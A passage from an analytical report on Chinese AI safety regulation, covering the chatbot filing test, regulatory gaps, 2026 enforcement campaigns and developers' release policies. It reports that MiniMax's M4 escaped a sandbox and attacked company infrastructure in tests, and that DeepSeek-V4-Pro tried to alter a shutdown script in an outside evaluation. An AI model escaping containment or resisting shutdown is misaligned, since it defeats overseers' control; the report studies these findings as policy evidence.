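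The company then builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and updates it at least monthly. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it updates weekly.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of the Core Socialist Values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
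| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors or useless answers in areas such as medicine and finance | 20 |

These minimums account for 1,130 questions, three-quarters of which are about discrimination or political and other prohibited content. The company can choose how to distribute the questions beyond these minimums.

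The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank for a test in which people judge the model's answers, and at least 1,000 for a test in which software judges them. In each test, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard applies this threshold to the model's direct output, before any filtering. A model can therefore pass even if 100 of 1,000 answers contain one of the risks, with keyword filters and other safeguards left to catch such answers in the live service.

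**Refusals.** Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, cover questions the chatbot should refuse and questions it should answer. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of those from the first bank and no more than 5 percent of those from the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so the chatbot must give acceptable answers to many political questions and can't pass by avoiding them all.

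The assessor also checks how the company runs the service. The company must tell users about the chatbot's limitations, handle complaints, employ people to monitor the service, and suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited material. It must also give users a convenient way to stop it from training on what they type, such as a setting within four clicks of the main screen. After an important model update, the company must assess safety again, but the standard allows it to do so in-house.

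### How much a passing score shows

The standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk, so a model can fail completely on one risk and still reach the 90 percent mark overall. If a bank of 2,000 questions had only 20 on a particular risk, a random draw of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, and getting all ten wrong would lower the score by one percentage point.

Companies also prepare the questions themselves. The standard suggests that they use a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training and then retest it. It does not require the practice questions to differ from those in the final assessment, so a high score could partly show that a model has learned to handle familiar wording. Regulators and outside evaluators can also use the standard, and testing with their own questions would be a stronger check.

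CSET's researchers write in *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) that the standards mainly reflect the leadership's concern about content the Party finds objectionable, and that it is unclear how closely companies will follow them as they rush to release new models. Filing gives companies a strong reason to meet the standard once, so this doubt applies more to what they do afterwards, such as updating keywords weekly and repeating assessments after each new version.

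### Duties and statements of principle

Official texts often place enforceable duties beside general aims, and foreign summaries can fail to distinguish them. Article 20, the AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, only sets out what the state will do, and no penalty clause refers to it. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, nevertheless describe the law as containing "dedicated AI compliance provisions".

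The rest of the Cybersecurity Law does bind AI companies, just as it binds other network operators. For example, they must protect their systems and remove banned content. The AI article is useful in practice because it gives agencies a statement in national law to cite when they write more detailed rules.

The generative AI measures contain both guidance for officials and duties for providers. Article 3, on giving development and security equal weight, guides officials and would be almost impossible for a company to violate. A provider breaches Article 4 if its chatbot produces content the article forbids, and Article 21 sets out the possible consequences. The ethics measures have a similar mix. The duty to set up a committee comes after several articles on promoting standards, training and research.

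GB/T 45654-2025 is legally a recommendation, but it works much like a requirement for a company that wants to launch a chatbot. Some items in the standard are optional. For instance, companies need not show that their rules for data annotators cover all 31 risks.

### Where the rules stop

The map below covers duties in force in late 2026 and leaves out voluntary texts such as the Governance Framework.

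| Subject | Do binding AI rules reach it? | Closest duty |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Partly | Ethics review, mostly by the company's own committee |
| Open-weight release | Unclear | Filing, if someone offers the model as a public service |
| Services for users abroad | Mostly not | Registration of exports of listed technology |
| Cyberattack capability | No required test | General bans on illegal content and hacking tools |
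| Help with biological weapons | No required test | General bans on content that endangers security or health |
| Loss of control | Only in general terms | The ethics committee's questions about human control |

**Research and internal use.** Under the exemption in Article 2, a company could train a very capable model and use it to write code or develop the next model without filing it. The cybersecurity and data laws would still apply, but they do not require the company to find out what the model can do. The ethics measures could also apply if the company judged that the work might pose ethical risks. It would then have to report each year on its ethics committee's work through a national platform, and register any project that required outside review. An internal coding model does not clearly belong to any of the three kinds of work that require such review. Officials might therefore learn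 about the committee without learning that the company had built a dangerous model.

**Open-weight release.** The generative AI measures regulate services that generate content for the public, and publishing a model's parameters is not obviously such a service. On a narrow reading, the duty to file would fall on whoever used the parameters to run a public chatbot. The deep synthesis provisions allow a broader reading, since a developer might count as a "technical supporter" of the services that others build. Large developers usually have to file anyway because they run their own chatbots. But the assessment tests the model as the company supplies it. Someone who downloads the parameters can retrain the model to answer questions it used to refuse, and the original score is then a poor guide to its behaviour.

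The standard sets duties for models that run on a user's own device. The provider must include a keyword filter, keep safety logs and send security updates when the device is online. These duties suit a phone maker that controls the software on its phones, but they would be hard to apply to a modified copy of a model running on a third party's server.

**Services for users abroad.** The generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in China, wherever the company is based. A foreign company that doesn't comply can have its service blocked by the CAC, while a Chinese company that serves only users abroad is outside their scope. The companion rules take the same approach. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that the draft excluded products for overseas users and for internal use. The final version, like the draft, covers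 services for the public in China. The duty to register technology exports does not require a developer to show that a model is safe for foreign users.

**Cyberattack capability.** GB/T 45654-2025 contains many security requirements, nearly all of them meant to protect the model. Companies must audit their code, look for backdoors, watch for malicious inputs, and keep the systems that train the model separate from those that run it. An assessor could count malware as content that endangers national security or that other laws prohibit, but the test need not include any questions about malware.

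The test is also limited because it measures whether single answers are acceptable, while a serious attack may take an agent many steps that each look harmless on their own. A model that refuses to write a virus in a chat could still find and exploit a weakness with the right tools. The Cybersecurity Law separately forbids people to provide programs made specifically for breaking into networks, but that ban suits a hacking tool better than a general-purpose model that can also hack.

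**Biological misuse.** Instructions for spreading a disease would probably count as endangering national security or other people's health, so the model should refuse to give them. But the standard requires no test questions about biology and no assessor who understands it. A keyword filter can catch the name of a dangerous pathogen, but it is much less likely to catch a series of technical questions that never mention the pathogen. Recognising the danger of those questions taken together requires expert knowledge.

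**Loss of control.** The ethics measures come closest to addressing this risk. A committee must consider whether users can control, guide and intervene in a system's basic operation, and whether the developers have plans for monitoring and emergencies. Highly autonomous systems for safety-related situations also need the outside review. But the measures don't specify any tests or set a threshold at which a project must stop, so a committee could approve a model without checking whether it deceives its operators, copies itself or tries to avoid being shut down.

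Article 26 of the ethics measures may weaken even this check. It lets a project skip the outside review if the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI already require filing and the filing takes ethical requirements into account. This is presumably meant to spare companies two reviews of the same product. But the filing standard has no test for loss of control. If officials accept filing as a substitute, a developer could release a highly autonomous model to the public without any outside expert checking whether people can keep control of it.

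## When do the authorities punish?

Chinese authorities often punish AI providers for banned content, missing labels or services that the operator never filed. They rarely publish the size of a fine, and many of their measures target people who make content with AI rather than companies that develop models. The most drastic known measure of 2026 was the order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, a case about technology leaving China. The claim that China avoids enforcement in AI therefore holds for frontier risk but not in general. None of the cases in the CAC's enforcement notices of July and September 2026 concerned a model's dangerous capabilities.

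### The 2026 campaign

Much of the enforcement happens in special campaigns, in which regulators across the country act against a list of abuses for a limited time. In April 2026, the CAC started one against "chaos" in AI applications. In the first phase, regulators checked the services themselves for unfiled models, weak content filters, missing labels and data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading material for models to learn.

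According to the CAC's first-phase notice (July 2026), regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. They also took more than 1,300 AI-related goods off sale and removed nine open-source datasets. The datasets are the only items of these that developers use to build models, but the CAC did not name them or explain what was wrong with them.

The second phase turned to what people produce with AI, such as false news, violent or vulgar material, impersonations and content that harms children. The CAC's second-phase notice (September 2026) reported more than 5.61 million items deleted "so far". The Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026) presented this as the total for the whole campaign. But the CAC had already reported more than 6 million deleted items in July, so unless it revised that count, the September figures must cover only the second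 phase. If the two phases don't overlap, the campaign covered about 11.6 million items, 75,000 accounts and 16,400 products.

The CAC had run a similar campaign a year earlier. Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign* describes a three-month campaign, also in two phases, launched on 30 April 2025. The first-phase totals come from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025).

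| What regulators counted | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted items | Over 960,000 | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts | Nearly 3,700 | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| AI products, websites and apps | Over 3,500 | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |

Between the two first phases, the number of products rose fourfold and the number of accounts sevenfold. Some of that growth may come from the way local offices count. By 12 June 2025, Shanghai alone had reported deleting more than 820,000 posts and taking down about 2,700 AI agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). If the national totals included these figures, Shanghai's AI agents made up more than three-quarters of the products counted nationwide. That would mean either that Shanghai was far more active than other places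 or that other places reported less of what they did.

The totals also don't show how many companies received a formal penalty. The CAC's word for its handling of products, *chuzhi*, means only "dealt with" and could cover anything from a closure to an order to add a label. For most of the user accounts it gave as examples, the CAC wrote that they had been handled according to "law and agreements". The agreements are presumably the platforms' terms of service, so in many cases a company such as Douyin or Weibo probably suspended a user under its own rules.

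Most of the examples from the second phase concern users. Some had used AI to turn classic novels such as *Journey to the West* into lurid stories, and others had invented disaster scenes or put a celebrity's face on vulgar dances. Only one of the seven groups concerns AI products, specifically agents whose cover pictures, profiles or conversations contained pornography or other material harmful to minors. The CAC wrote that operators who refused to correct such problems faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure, but it did not say how many had received each penalty.

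Regulators had also punished users in a separate action in February 2026. They penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items over AI-made content without proper labels, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). They also ordered platforms to carry out more inspections, which left much of the work to the companies.

### Talks and penalties in the same campaign

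Regulators treated talks and penalties as parts of the same policy during the 2026 campaign. In the first-phase notice, the CAC described how Guangdong, the southern province where Tencent is based, combined technical inspections and manual checks with on-site supervision and *yuetan chengjie*. The phrase can mean "talks and punishment" or "punishment by talk". Either reading links talks to punishment, which supports the scholars who see a talk as more than advice.

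Regulators in Zhejiang, Alibaba's home province, combined advice with penalties. They examined the problems of important local platforms one company at a time, advised them on compliance and pressed them to improve their internal controls. They also penalised a number of AI apps with serious problems. Shanghai's regulators urged platforms to inspect themselves and correct any problems they found.

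It is less clear what officials asked of the best-known chatbots. Yangcheng Evening News reported that regulators had pressed ByteDance (Doubao), Tencent (Yuanbao), Alibaba (Qwen) and Baidu (Ernie) to inspect their own chatbots, especially for content harmful to minors. The CAC's notice contains no such instruction, only a statement that these services had checked their training material more strictly, limited prohibited output and improved their labelling. The newspaper may have known more than the CAC published, or it may have applied Shanghai's general request to the four chatbots.

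The same newspaper reported that Guangdong had held group talks with platforms, while the CAC mentioned a regular working meeting and separate demands to correct faults in several apps. A working meeting need not involve any accusation, so outsiders who count talks from press reports could easily include meetings that officials would not call *yuetan*.

App stores enforced some of the rules on the CAC's behalf. Huawei's store, for example, began checking whether AI apps had completed their filing and labelled their output. A small developer that fails such a check loses access to customers without any penalty from the state.

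### Penalties against individual providers

On 15 September 2026, the CAC published ten enforcement cases from across the country in *Typical Enforcement Cases in Cybersecurity and Other Fields* (2026). Two involved AI providers.

One company in Sichuan ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, for chatting with AI and generating images. It had added neither visible labels nor hidden metadata to its output and had not completed a security assessment. The CAC cited the deep synthesis provisions, the labelling measures and its 2018 rules on security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. Regulators ordered the company to take the mini-program offline.

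The other was a company in Jiangsu whose two websites served as an "API relay", passing users' questions to several large models. The company had breached the generative AI measures and the 2018 rules by not carrying out a security assessment. The local regulator gave it a warning and ordered it to correct the fault and deal strictly with the staff responsible. The CAC based this case on "content security", not on the data leaks that had worried the Ministry of State Security, and did not mention whether the models were foreign.

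According to the notice, neither AI company was fined, although six of the other eight organisations were. One likely reason is that the AI rules the CAC cited do not set fines of their own. The six fines were for breaches of the older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, in cases such as hacked websites, stolen files and unlawful collection of customers' facial data. However, losing a product can cost a small company more than a modest fine.

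The CAC published no amounts for the six fines and did not name any of the ten companies in full. It described one, for example, as "a certain technology company" in Sichuan. Such a notice warns the industry but does little damage to the offender's reputation. The CAC did name ByteDance's products in the labelling case of April 2026, but it again did not publish the amount of any fine, so it is impossible to tell whether the case cost ByteDance money as well as harming its reputation.

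The clearest example of escalation comes from outside AI. Regulators first ordered a hospital in Henan to fix a system that exposed patients' records. When they checked again, they found 700 vulnerabilities and fined both the hospital and the manager responsible. The descriptions of the two AI cases mention no earlier request to correct the problem, so companies can't rely on getting one.

Companies that build on someone else's model are especially at risk, because many assume that the model's filing covers them too. *Has Your Company Filed Its AI?* (Zhu and Lü 2026), an article by two lawyers at Jincheng Tongda, describes an inspection in which local regulators rejected this argument. The company had connected its app to a filed model through an API. Officials told it to file or register the app itself and correct the fault.

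Under the CAC's system, an app that directly uses a filed model generally only has to register with the local regulator, but a company that substantially retrains the model may have to file it as a new service. Zhu and Lü point out that no public rule sets the exact boundary between the two. They advise companies to consider whether the model's parameters or abilities have changed and who controls the result. Until regulators set a clearer test, a company that fine-tunes a model could choose the wrong procedure in good faith.

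Many more companies completed one of the two procedures during the campaign. The number of filed services rose from 868 at the end of April 2026 to 1,245 at the end of October, and the number of registered apps and functions from 530 to 955, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (November 2026). The campaign may have pushed companies to register, but the number of AI products was probably growing anyway.

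### The police inspect filed models

The police have begun to inspect AI models and services that have already been filed or registered. The cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security had local police carry out these inspections during 2026. In a statement on the results dated 6 December, which National Business Daily's *Generative AI Security Needs Our Joint Protection* (2026) reproduces, the bureau called filing "an admission procedure, not proof of safety."

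The inspectors found weaknesses in information security, network security and data security. Most operators had concentrated on making "the model say fewer wrong things" and could not show that they controlled how the model's output and data moved or what people used them for. The largest part of the filing standard's test measures whether a model gives acceptable answers, so a company that prepares mainly for that test would end up with the strengths and weaknesses the police describe.

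The bureau also found companies that had bought security equipment they did not use and written policies they did not follow. It warned that if a company could not prove it had carried out a policy, the policy would not help it in an inspection and might even count as evidence of poor management. The inspections are based on the ministry's Order No. 176, which governs police supervision of cybersecurity. The order does not depend on the CAC's AI rules, so a company that satisfies the CAC can still get into trouble with the police.

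The statement mentions no penalties or company names and doesn't give the number of inspections. It is good evidence that the police have started to supervise filed models, but it doesn't show how severely they treat failures.

Sheng, Liu and Yao (2026), researchers at the ministry's own Third Research Institute, find that the police, the CAC and the industry ministry have overlapping and unclear duties over AI-generated content, which makes supervision less effective. They recommend clear boundaries between the agencies and a system for sharing information. The researchers work for one of these agencies, which has an interest in where the boundaries fall, but their complaint is consistent with the law, which lets several departments supervise the same chatbot.

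### DeepSeek, Moonshot and the data sent to Anthropic

In September 2026, the CAC reportedly reacted within twelve days to an alleged leak of Chinese data. On 10 September, the US company Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese developers of distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one). Anthropic alleged that the developers had relayed customers' requests to its Claude models to collect the answers. By 22 September, the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cites people with knowledge of the matter.

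The CAC had first summoned all seven companies: Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, puts the total number of exchanges in Anthropic's report at roughly 190 million. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million, Moonshot for about 23 million and DeepSeek for more than 12 million. If the CAC had cared most about the scale of the copying, it would have started with Alibaba. Jing Yang, a reporter at The Information, wrote that the inquiry focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the detailed examples in Anthropic's report.

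Collecting those examples from Claude may break Anthropic's terms of use, but sending Chinese users' questions to an American company may also break China's rules on data leaving the country. Sputnik's *China Investigates Data Security at DeepSeek and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that CAC staff visited both companies' offices and questioned managers and employees to find out how serious the leak was. The authorities reportedly feared that the United States had obtained sensitive data from the Chinese military, police and companies. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet summarising Western reports, so its article adds detail but does not independently confirm them.

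The CAC had not decided on any penalty by 22 September, and neither company had commented publicly. If the reports are accurate, officials used a summons to gather information from a group of companies and then investigated two of them further. This is closer to the graduated approach in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid than the Didi case was.

The CAC recently punished a similar breach. In one of the September enforcement cases, a Shanghai company had sent customers' names, telephone numbers, email addresses and passwords to data centres abroad without the required security assessment. The regulator fined it under the Personal Information Protection Law and the rules on cross-border data. Didi's $1.2 billion fine also rested largely on violations involving personal information. A serious finding against DeepSeek or Moonshot could therefore cost them far more than a breach of the labelling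 rules.

### The order to undo the Manus sale

In April 2026, the NDRC blocked the $2 billion sale of Manus to Meta, even though Manus had moved to Singapore. The order had greater consequences than any known penalty for content. By comparison, the highest fine in any of the AI-specific rules is about $30,000.

An investment review concerns who controls a company and its technology, so the order was not a punishment for an unsafe product. The authorities could have objected in the same way to the sale of an agent that had passed every safety test. If the reported export control investigation finds that Manus broke the law, the case will involve wrongdoing as well as a blocked investment.

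The case also limits what one can infer from the large number of talks about technology leakage. Officials discussed investment and exports privately with companies, but they were willing to use a formal order when a valuable company was about to come under American ownership.

### Enforcement by type of harm

The known cases against individual AI companies in 2026 mainly involve content, data and technology transfer. The table groups them by the authorities' apparent concern, because a missing security assessment, for example, could worry them for more than one reason.

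| Harm | Company | Legal grounds | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | ByteDance | Labelling duties | Talk, correction order, warning and penalties, amount unpublished |
| Content | Sichuan mini-program operator | Deep synthesis, labelling and security assessment rules | Order to take the program offline |
| Content | Jiangsu relay operator | Generative AI measures and security assessment rules | Correction order and warning |
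| Data | DeepSeek and Moonshot AI | None announced in the reports | Inquiry, with no penalty by 22 September |
| Technology transfer | Manus and Meta | Security review of foreign investment | Order to undo the sale |
| Frontier risk | None in the CAC's notices | None | None |

Content cases are by far the most common, and their known consequences are usually mild. The authorities have acted less often over data and technology transfer, but more was at stake for the companies in those cases. This pattern is only rough because there are so few cases. Undisclosed penalty amounts also make it hard to compare ByteDance's penalty with the others.

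The authorities could have penalized a company for a model's dangerous capabilities without the notices mentioning it, because the CAC described only a handful of the thousands of products it dealt with. But the abuses it told local regulators to look for did not include a model's skill at hacking or its knowledge of biological weapons. Officials would also have had trouble finding legal grounds for a penalty, since no binding rule requires a test for either.

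The campaign touched on cyber misuse in one place. In its first-phase notice, the CAC praised MiniMax for detecting and blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software with its AI, but did not mention punishing any developer that lacked such a safeguard.

The police may have more room to act. In its December statement, the cybersecurity bureau advised companies to recognise the intent behind high-risk requests, block them and check why users were asking sensitive questions. An inspector who considered these safeguards part of a company's existing security duties could penalise the company for failing to stop misuse, without a new AI law. The penalty would still be for how the company runs its service, and a developer that kept a dangerous model for internal use might never face such an inspection.

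## Have developers changed what they do?

Several leading Chinese developers became more cautious about releasing their strongest models in the second half of 2026, though no penalties over frontier risk were publicly known. Z.ai delayed publishing a model's weights. Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from its training data, MiniMax held back some of a model's capabilities, and DeepSeek set conditions for future open releases. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own statements, and none of it shows directly why they acted.

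### Published safety results are rare

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, counted how often nine leading Chinese developers (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) had published safety results for their models. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and looked for results it could match to a specific model. The figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report.

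| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The timing matters most for open-weight models, because if a developer publishes a worrying result a month after releasing the weights, people will already have downloaded them.

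The count could hide a recent improvement, because it gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model and goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere tested for dangerous capabilities. It also stops before most of the steps that companies took that autumn. And a published safety result may not concern frontier risk, since a company could test only for offensive or illegal content.

Concordia AI's survey found that three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluations. This figure is less bleak than SemiAnalysis's because the survey counted companies rather than models. A developer that published one evaluation and then released 50 untested models would still be counted in such a survey as having published an evaluation, but it would do badly in SemiAnalysis's count.

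Neither figure shows how much testing companies do in private. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relay a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed a frontier risk evaluation without disclosing it. They add that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. If so, official attention could make companies test more and publish less, and a count of publications would not show the extra testing.

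DeepSeek has been more open about how it builds its models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* includes the company's admission that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. In another document, DeepSeek explained how it filtered data and warned that people could abuse its models. Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* connects that document with growing official oversight. Such disclosures help outsiders understand a model but don't show how well it can hack.

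### Delays and withheld capabilities

Z.ai cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given that reason for a delay before. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company had also added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

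Only the last of these safeguards stays with the model after someone downloads it, and retraining can undo it. At the end of September, Anthropic published test results and concluded that GLM-5.3 was weakly protected and that users could easily get harmful content from it (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has accused it of copying, so it isn't a neutral judge. Z.ai released the weights in October anyway. The delay gave Z.ai time to add protections but did not keep the model out of circulation for long.

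Moonshot changed the model itself by removing cyberattack material from the training data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from its general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove.

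Even so, Moonshot's step is better evidence of changed behaviour than a written promise, because the company accepted a lower score on a capability that defenders also value. The step also suits open-weight models, because users who download the weights can't undo the measure without teaching the model the missing material, which takes data and expertise.

MiniMax's own tests of its new flagship model, M4, showed why a developer might withhold some capabilities. The model broke modern encryption schemes for which nobody had published an attack. It also combined several software flaws to escape a sandbox and attack MiniMax's infrastructure, after which the company strengthened its defences. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and would offer them only to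 a small group of "compliant domestic research institutions".

How well this works depends on how MiniMax made the restriction. A user could probably undo trained refusals, but would find it harder to restore knowledge that the public version never had. The word "domestic" suggests that the arrangement is meant to limit the spread of Chinese technology as well as misuse, since a foreign university with excellent security would not qualify. Ma's article appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper with an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible, and the account of M4's abilities comes from MiniMax.

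Comparable evidence for Alibaba and Tencent is harder to find. Alibaba has long offered both closed and open-weight models, so keeping a model closed does not by itself indicate a new concern about safety.

### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek went furthest in writing down when it would withhold a model. In an earlier document about its training methods, DeepSeek said it published all its model weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use and modify them. On 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page summary of a systemic risk management policy. The policy still commits DeepSeek to open weights, but not for every model.

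DeepSeek's evaluation covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The most detailed account is Cheng (2026), *DeepSeek Just Rewrote the Rules! Not All Models Can Be Open-Sourced*. In each area, the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because a model that can deceive people may rarely do so.

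DeepSeek approves online services and weight releases separately. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model approved for DeepSeek's website or API does not automatically qualify for download. DeepSeek's filters and monitoring run on its own servers and do not come with the downloaded weights. DeepSeek must therefore test a model in all four areas without the filters before any open release, according to Liu Xiaojie's *DeepSeek Publishes AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

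The company then compares the model with the strongest downloadable models and with the leading closed models, which people can only use through an API. It uses this comparison to assign the model a tier in each area.

| Tier | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without filters, and the ethics committee's approval |
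| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | No release unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin, plus the committee's approval |

A red-line analysis estimates how close the remaining risk is to a level DeepSeek considers unacceptable. Some of the red lines come from version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. For an L2 model, DeepSeek must also prefer safeguards that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages.

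The ethics committee supervises and carries out the policy. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts. If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, the release doesn't go ahead. DeepSeek can then pause it, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to Ifeng's *DeepSeek Publishes AI Systemic Risk Management Policy* (2026).

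The committee's formal power to block a release is significant, but its members work for the company that wants to release the model. Liu Xiaojie doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The policy also applies to releases, so a model that DeepSeek uses only to develop its next model would not need either approval.

### A model's path through the tiers

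Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is unusually good at hacking. On a test of 100 hacking tasks, it solves 70, while the best downloadable model solves 60 and the best closed model solves 85. These numbers are invented, and real evaluators would use more than one test. In the other three areas, DeepSeek's model is weaker than the best downloadable one.

The model is therefore L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for everything else. DeepSeek could offer it online once its tests showed that filters and monitoring kept the risk acceptable. To publish the weights, it would have to repeat the tests without filters, analyse how close the model came to the red line for cyberattacks and persuade the committee. The committee might approve a release in stages, or ask for a version with less knowledge of hacking, like the one Moonshot produced.

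If the model solved 90 tasks, it would be L3 for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek would have to keep the weights private unless it could document a safety margin. The hard questions Cheng raises include how large that margin must be.

Now suppose DeepSeek waits, and a competitor publishes the weights of a model that solves 75 tasks. DeepSeek's model, which still solves 70, drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. This makes some sense, because a criminal could download the competitor's model instead. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could match the last open release, and dangerous capabilities could spread without any one company appearing to add much risk. DeepSeek's evaluators are supposed to record both a model's marginal and its cumulative contribution to risk, which could catch the problem. By Cheng's account, however, the red-line analysis starts only at L2,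 so this model would not undergo it.

The strictest tier may also have little effect on DeepSeek for now. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors. A developer that trails the best closed models will seldom produce an L3 model, though it may often produce the strongest open-weight model. The policy is therefore most likely to change a decision at L2.

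Outsiders should be able to check some of those decisions. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a short document describing the model, with every general-purpose release. The card should say which risks the company assessed, summarise what it and any outside evaluators found, and explain why the company released the model. Doing this at launch would be unusual, since SemiAnalysis found it for only nine of 857 models.

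### Concordia AI's evaluation

DeepSeek had already commissioned an outside organisation, Concordia AI, to assess its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 for systemic risks. Concordia AI published its report on 25 November. In some tests, the model tried to alter a script that was meant to shut it down. These attempts were much more common without the provider's filters.

That difference supports DeepSeek's decision to test open-weight models without filters, because testing the online version would make the downloadable version look safer than it is. The finding comes from an artificial test and does not show that the model would resist a shutdown in ordinary use. DeepSeek also chose and commissioned the evaluator, although publishing an unflattering result is some evidence that the evaluator was independent.

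The policy appeared eight days after the evaluation. A company could hardly design three tiers and set up a committee that quickly in response to a report, so DeepSeek probably prepared the policy and the evaluation as parts of the same effort.

### Did officials cause the changes?

Officials gave developers many signals before December. In July 2026, state bodies began building a safety benchmark for large models, though *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and false answers as its concerns. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts expected Beijing to change how it regulated open-weight models. In September, senior officials warned about hacking and loss of control.

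On 16 November, the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Three days later, Xi met US President Donald Trump, who said afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. DeepSeek published its policy within two weeks of that remark. A company that follows politics closely could have seen an advantage in acting before the government asked.

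Some readers took the *Qiushi* article as the journal's own view, but it didn't call for a slowdown. Even if official warnings make Chinese developers more cautious in some areas, developers have kept pursuing AI that improves itself, which is usually described as the route to the "intelligence explosion" the article warned about. Z.ai, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

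The closest known link between a meeting and a change in conduct involves Z.ai. It attended the commerce ministry's consultation meetings in early summer and delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights in August. But the meetings were reportedly about foreign access, and Z.ai's later release did not limit that access. The delay therefore probably had another cause, unless officials asked only for better safeguards.

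Official policy also gives developers reasons to keep releasing weights. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe government support for open-weight models in *Beyond DeepSeek*, but warn that it may not last. The draft export controls of October would give open-source AI technology automatic licences. A company that holds back weights is therefore stricter than the published rules require, so informal instructions remain a possible explanation.

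A binding rule may explain the ethics committee in DeepSeek's policy better than talks do. The ethics review measures of spring 2026 require companies doing risky AI work to set up an ethics committee, and China's general rules on science ethics reviews have required such committees to have at least seven members since 2023. DeepSeek's committee has a matching name and the same minimum size. The company probably had to create such a committee anyway, and then gave it a power over weight releases that the ethics rules do not mention.

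### Commitments, criticism and the EU's code

The industry's own promises are a weaker explanation, because signing a commitment has so far been a poor guide to which companies act. DeepSeek signed the Alliance's commitments in December 2024 but published no comparable policy for almost two years, while Moonshot acted though it was not among the first signatories. Z.ai and MiniMax, unlike DeepSeek, signed the Seoul commitments, but they missed the deadline for the safety frameworks they had promised.

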